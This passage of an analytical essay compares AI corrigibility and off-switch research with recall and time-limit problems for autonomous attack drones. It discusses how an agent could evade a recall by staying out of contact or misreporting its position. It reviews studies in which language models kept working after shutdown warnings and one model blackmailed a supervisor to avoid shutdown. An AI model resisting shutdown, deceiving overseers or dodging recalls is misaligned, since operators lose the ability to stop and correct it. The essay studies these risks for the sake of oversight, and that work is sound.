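A lease makes the drone stop at noon, whatever value it puts on the attack. But if the drone is a maximiser and still values the attack at 5, it loses 5 when the lease runs out, so it has a reason to slow its clock or rush the attack at 11:59. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that a machine has no reason to cooperate with a random cut-off, because the cut-off carries no information about whether the machine's action is good, and waiting for it is never better than the best immediate choice. A timer is much the same as a random cut-off for the machine, unless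 it treats the commander's choice of noon as evidence that later attacks are more likely to do harm. It is safer to put the timer in separate hardware that the planning software can't change.

### When the human is wrong or can't see

The machine has less reason to ask if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. In the attack example, suppose headquarters gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the attack is good or bad. Asking is then worth 9 − 13*e*, which drops below 5, the value of attacking without asking, once *e* passes about 31 percent. Forged messages count towards *e*, so an enemy who forges enough of them gives the machine a reason to ignore headquarters.

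Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human knows the value of the robot's action, which here is an attack. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by restating the game as one in which the human knows the value and the robot has only beliefs about it. In a war, headquarters and the drone are more likely to each have part of the relevant information. For example, headquarters knows about a ceasefire, while the drone's sensors detect a launcher raising its missile.

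Suppose headquarters never approves a bad attack, but its video is so poor that it also stops a share *s* of the good ones. Asking is then worth 9(1 − *s*), which is less than 5 if *s* is above 44 percent. A maximiser would bypass this headquarters even though its approvals are always right. Better video would reduce the incentive to do so, and so would a rule that the machine must ask regardless of what it calculates.

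*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a machine that learns a person's preferences from their signals. If the person is fully rational, the machine never disables its off switch. If the person makes mistakes, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, and even then it may disable it. Overconfidence is therefore dangerous in itself, because a target-recognition program that puts the chance of harm at zero gains nothing by asking a human, and expects a worse result from asking if there is any possibility of human error.

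### Later work on shutdown

A drone that learns by trial and error may learn the wrong lesson from being recalled. If operators recall it during training whenever it nears a village, it may learn to avoid their radio range instead of the village. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this kind of problem in 2016. They looked for learning methods that are "safely interruptible", meaning that interruptions don't change what the machine eventually learns to do. Some common methods already have this property under suitable conditions. Safe interruptibility removes a reason to avoid the operators, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to keep the link working.

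The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more pessimistic result in 2024. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains that under six assumptions, a machine that prefers the outcome it expects without a shutdown will reliably try to prevent one. One assumption is that the machine's preferences depend only on results, not on whether it tampered with the shutdown button to get them.

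Thorstad objects that a request changes the situation. His dog prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. A request to shut down is likewise evidence that somebody expects harm if the machine continues, and a machine that cares about human preferences would comply. This is a good objection when the request arrives, but a machine that can fly behind a ridge may never receive it. Whether it flies there depends on what it prefers before anybody asks. The robot in the off-switch game would prefer to stay in range, because hearing from a well-informed human is worth 4 to it.

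Thornley's remedy is to train machines to have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such a machine would prefer a good six-hour mission to a bad one but have no preference between a three-hour mission and a six-hour one. Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained software to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button changed how long the game lasted. The software learned to collect nearly as many coins as each game length allowed, and it chose the available lengths about equally often.

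This could help with leases, because the machine would have no preference for running past noon. However, it might still accept an extension. Software that picks every length equally often might extend its lease half the time when it can do so without giving anything up.

Thorstad objects that the training lowers performance. If a short game offers 1 coin and a longer one offers 100, the trained software collects about 50 on average, while ordinary software goes for the 100. The gap can grow without limit. For a weapon, some of this loss may be worth accepting, because a drone that passes up a chance to extend its mission does less harm than one that extends it without permission.

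*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks a machine's objectives instead of balancing them. Deferring to humans comes first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. No success at the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. Nayebi proves that a machine with these objectives defers to the human in an off-switch game with partial information. The paper also bounds the chance of a violation over longer tasks and for machines that create other machines, provided training has instilled the objectives accurately enough.

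A drone with this ranking would have a reason to restore contact before attacking, which neither the balancing proposal nor Thornley's provides. But if jamming makes contact impossible, the designer still has to choose whether silence counts as refusal. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether a machine modified by an attacker will ever break the rules. An army that recovers a captured drone should therefore reload its software from a trusted copy rather than try to prove the old software is still safe.

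*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a machine shutdown as its goal. If the machine escaped control and reached its own off button, it would press it and do no harm. The objection, listed in the last column of the first table, is that the machine might manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper considers this less serious than Soares and colleagues do. It looks more serious for a weapon, which could fire to frighten its operators into shutting it down.

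### How far does the comparison hold?

Both problems concern a system that acts on an old instruction its overseer would now change. Soares and colleagues assume that programmers will get a machine's goals wrong on the first attempt, and a commander giving an order is also trying to describe in advance what they will want later. Some of the remedies for corrigibility also apply to drones. The third condition, repairing a broken safety measure, becomes a lost-link rule requiring the drone to climb or turn back to regain a signal. The fourth becomes a requirement that every drone in a group pass on a recall.

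But a weapon with fixed rules has no motive to resist. It doesn't compare continuing with stopping, and it can't think of hiding behind a ridge to avoid a recall. Soares and colleagues write that it is "straightforward" to program simple machines to shut down at the press of a button, and that the difficulty begins with machines able to consider disabling the button. The hypothetical weapon described earlier, whose software rejects a recall because it conflicts with its objective, is closer to the problem they describe.

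Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) similarly defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control by "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. A jammed drone fits the last part of that definition but not the first, because the enemy's jammer, rather than the drone's software, has undermined control.

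A recall stops a weapon only if it arrives and the weapon obeys it. If a recall has a 20 percent chance of arriving and the weapon obeys 98 percent of the recalls it receives, the chance of stopping it is 19.6 percent. Perfect obedience would raise this only to 20 percent, while doubling the chance of arrival would raise it to about 39 percent. For today's drones, armies would therefore gain more from better communication links and shorter leases on delegated authority than from corrigibility research.

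The comparison also fails where a commander wants an order that nobody can undo. Corrigibility research treats resistance to correction as a defect, but systems for assured retaliation, such as Perimeter, need an order that an enemy can't call off.

The theory also doesn't settle who may give the correction. Soares and colleagues write about "the programmers" as if they were one group with one view, and the off-switch game has only one human. A machine could meet all four conditions and still obey a usurper. In March 2026, an Iranian unit that wanted to obey its legitimate overseers would first have had to decide whether the president was one of them.

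### A controller that interprets its orders

A capable AI agent could do some things better than a program with fixed rules. It might notice soldiers walking in the open and families driving home, raise its estimate of the chance that a ceasefire has begun from 0.1 to 0.3, and stop without waiting for a recall. A captain with sealed orders might reason similarly, and this ability would be an advantage for a drone that has lost contact.

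The same ability lets an agent read an order too broadly. It could decide that "missile launchers" includes the trucks that supply them, or that a commander who set a noon deadline would have allowed ten more minutes for a valuable target. The enemy could also stage signs of peace to protect its launchers. A rule that the agent may use inference only to narrow its authority would prevent overly broad readings, but a commander would have to accept that staged signs of peace would sometimes fool the agent.

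A drone that plans its own route can affect whether it stays in contact with command. It can fly in a valley's radio shadow, transmit at lower power or choose a frequency that the enemy is jamming. There are good military reasons for each of these choices, as there were for German submarines to stay submerged in 1945. A flight log would therefore rarely show whether the drone was trying to avoid the enemy or contact with headquarters.

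Testers could look for the difference by simulating the same mission many times, with hints of a coming recall in half the runs, and comparing how long the drone stays out of contact. If it is silent for an average of 20 minutes without the hints and 50 minutes with them, its planning software is probably avoiding the recall. The test works only if the software can't detect that it is in a simulation.

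This changes the earlier arithmetic, which treated arrival and obedience as separate. An agent inclined to disobey can also lower the chance that a recall arrives, and a strong link no longer guarantees that it will. Weapons with such controllers do face the problem that Soares and colleagues described:

| Condition | Drone with fixed rules | Capable AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | Obeys any valid recall it receives | May judge that the recall conflicts with its mission |
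| Don't deceive | Can't plan a deception | May misreport its position or what it has seen |
| Repair safety measures | Follows its lost-link setting | May neglect a link it could restore |
| Preserve correction | Doesn't create other systems | May launch or program drones that ignore recalls |

Keeping the lease timer in separate hardware is a partial answer. Soares and colleagues distrust such restraints and think it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a clever enough machine may find a way around them. They would prefer a machine with no reason to try. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that, so a weapon should have both a separate timer and an agent designed not to resist it. If one agent in a hundred would try to overrun its lease and the timer fails in one attempt in a hundred, one lease in 10,000 is overrun. The real rate would be higher,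 because an agent that tries to get past the timer will look for its weakest point.

### Do current AI models accept shutdown?

Researchers have tested this with language models, and some models carried on working when they should have stopped. In the largest study that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next time the model ran the command, a script would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

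Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. The researchers then added increasingly firm instructions:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

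(Thorstad gives only Grok 4's results for the last two instructions.)

The high initial rates are weak evidence of a wish to survive, because the researchers had told the models to finish a task and given them no reason to think that stopping mattered more. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased resistance in a model trying to preserve itself.

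Confusion about instructions is a better explanation, but it is only partly reassuring for weapons, because a recall may arrive garbled, without reasons, and in conflict with a detailed earlier order. If an army ran a thousand drones on a model that ignored the firmest instruction 2 percent of the time, about 20 would keep flying after a recall. The 2 percent figure comes from one model doing maths problems, so the rate in a weapon would probably differ.

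Another test produced something closer to deliberate resistance. Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was artificial, but the model tried to stop a human from shutting it down, which the second condition forbids.

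Thorstad accepts that such tests show resistance in some models and situations, but argues that they don't show future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. That is fair, since no real harm depended on whether the models in the maths test stopped, and most of the thirteen caused little concern. The models are also from 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones. An army would need evidence of what a model does when it can't reach its operators, and neither test examined that.

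### Microsoft's draft code

Developers have begun to write acceptance of shutdown into rules for their models. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. It runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes its main provisions:

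- A model may not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people.
- It may not use deception or collusion to evade oversight.
- It must stay within the bounds its operators set and may not expand its goals by itself.
- Any sub-agents to which it delegates work must follow safety limits at least as strict and honour shutdown instructions.

Users and the businesses that deploy the models can't override the red lines. The provisions closely match the first, second and fourth conditions in *Corrigibility*. The ban on self-expanded goals would also stop an agent from treating a lost link as permission to do more. None of the four matches the third condition, which requires a model to repair a broken off switch or report it.

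The code sets out how Microsoft wants its models to behave, but training may not produce that behaviour. Grok 4's results show that a plain instruction to accept shutdown can fail. A rule taught in training may work better than a sentence in a prompt, but Microsoft would have to test the trained models, including with their communications cut. A sub-agent can't obey a shutdown instruction that never reaches it, so the rule on delegation also needs a time limit on the delegated authority.
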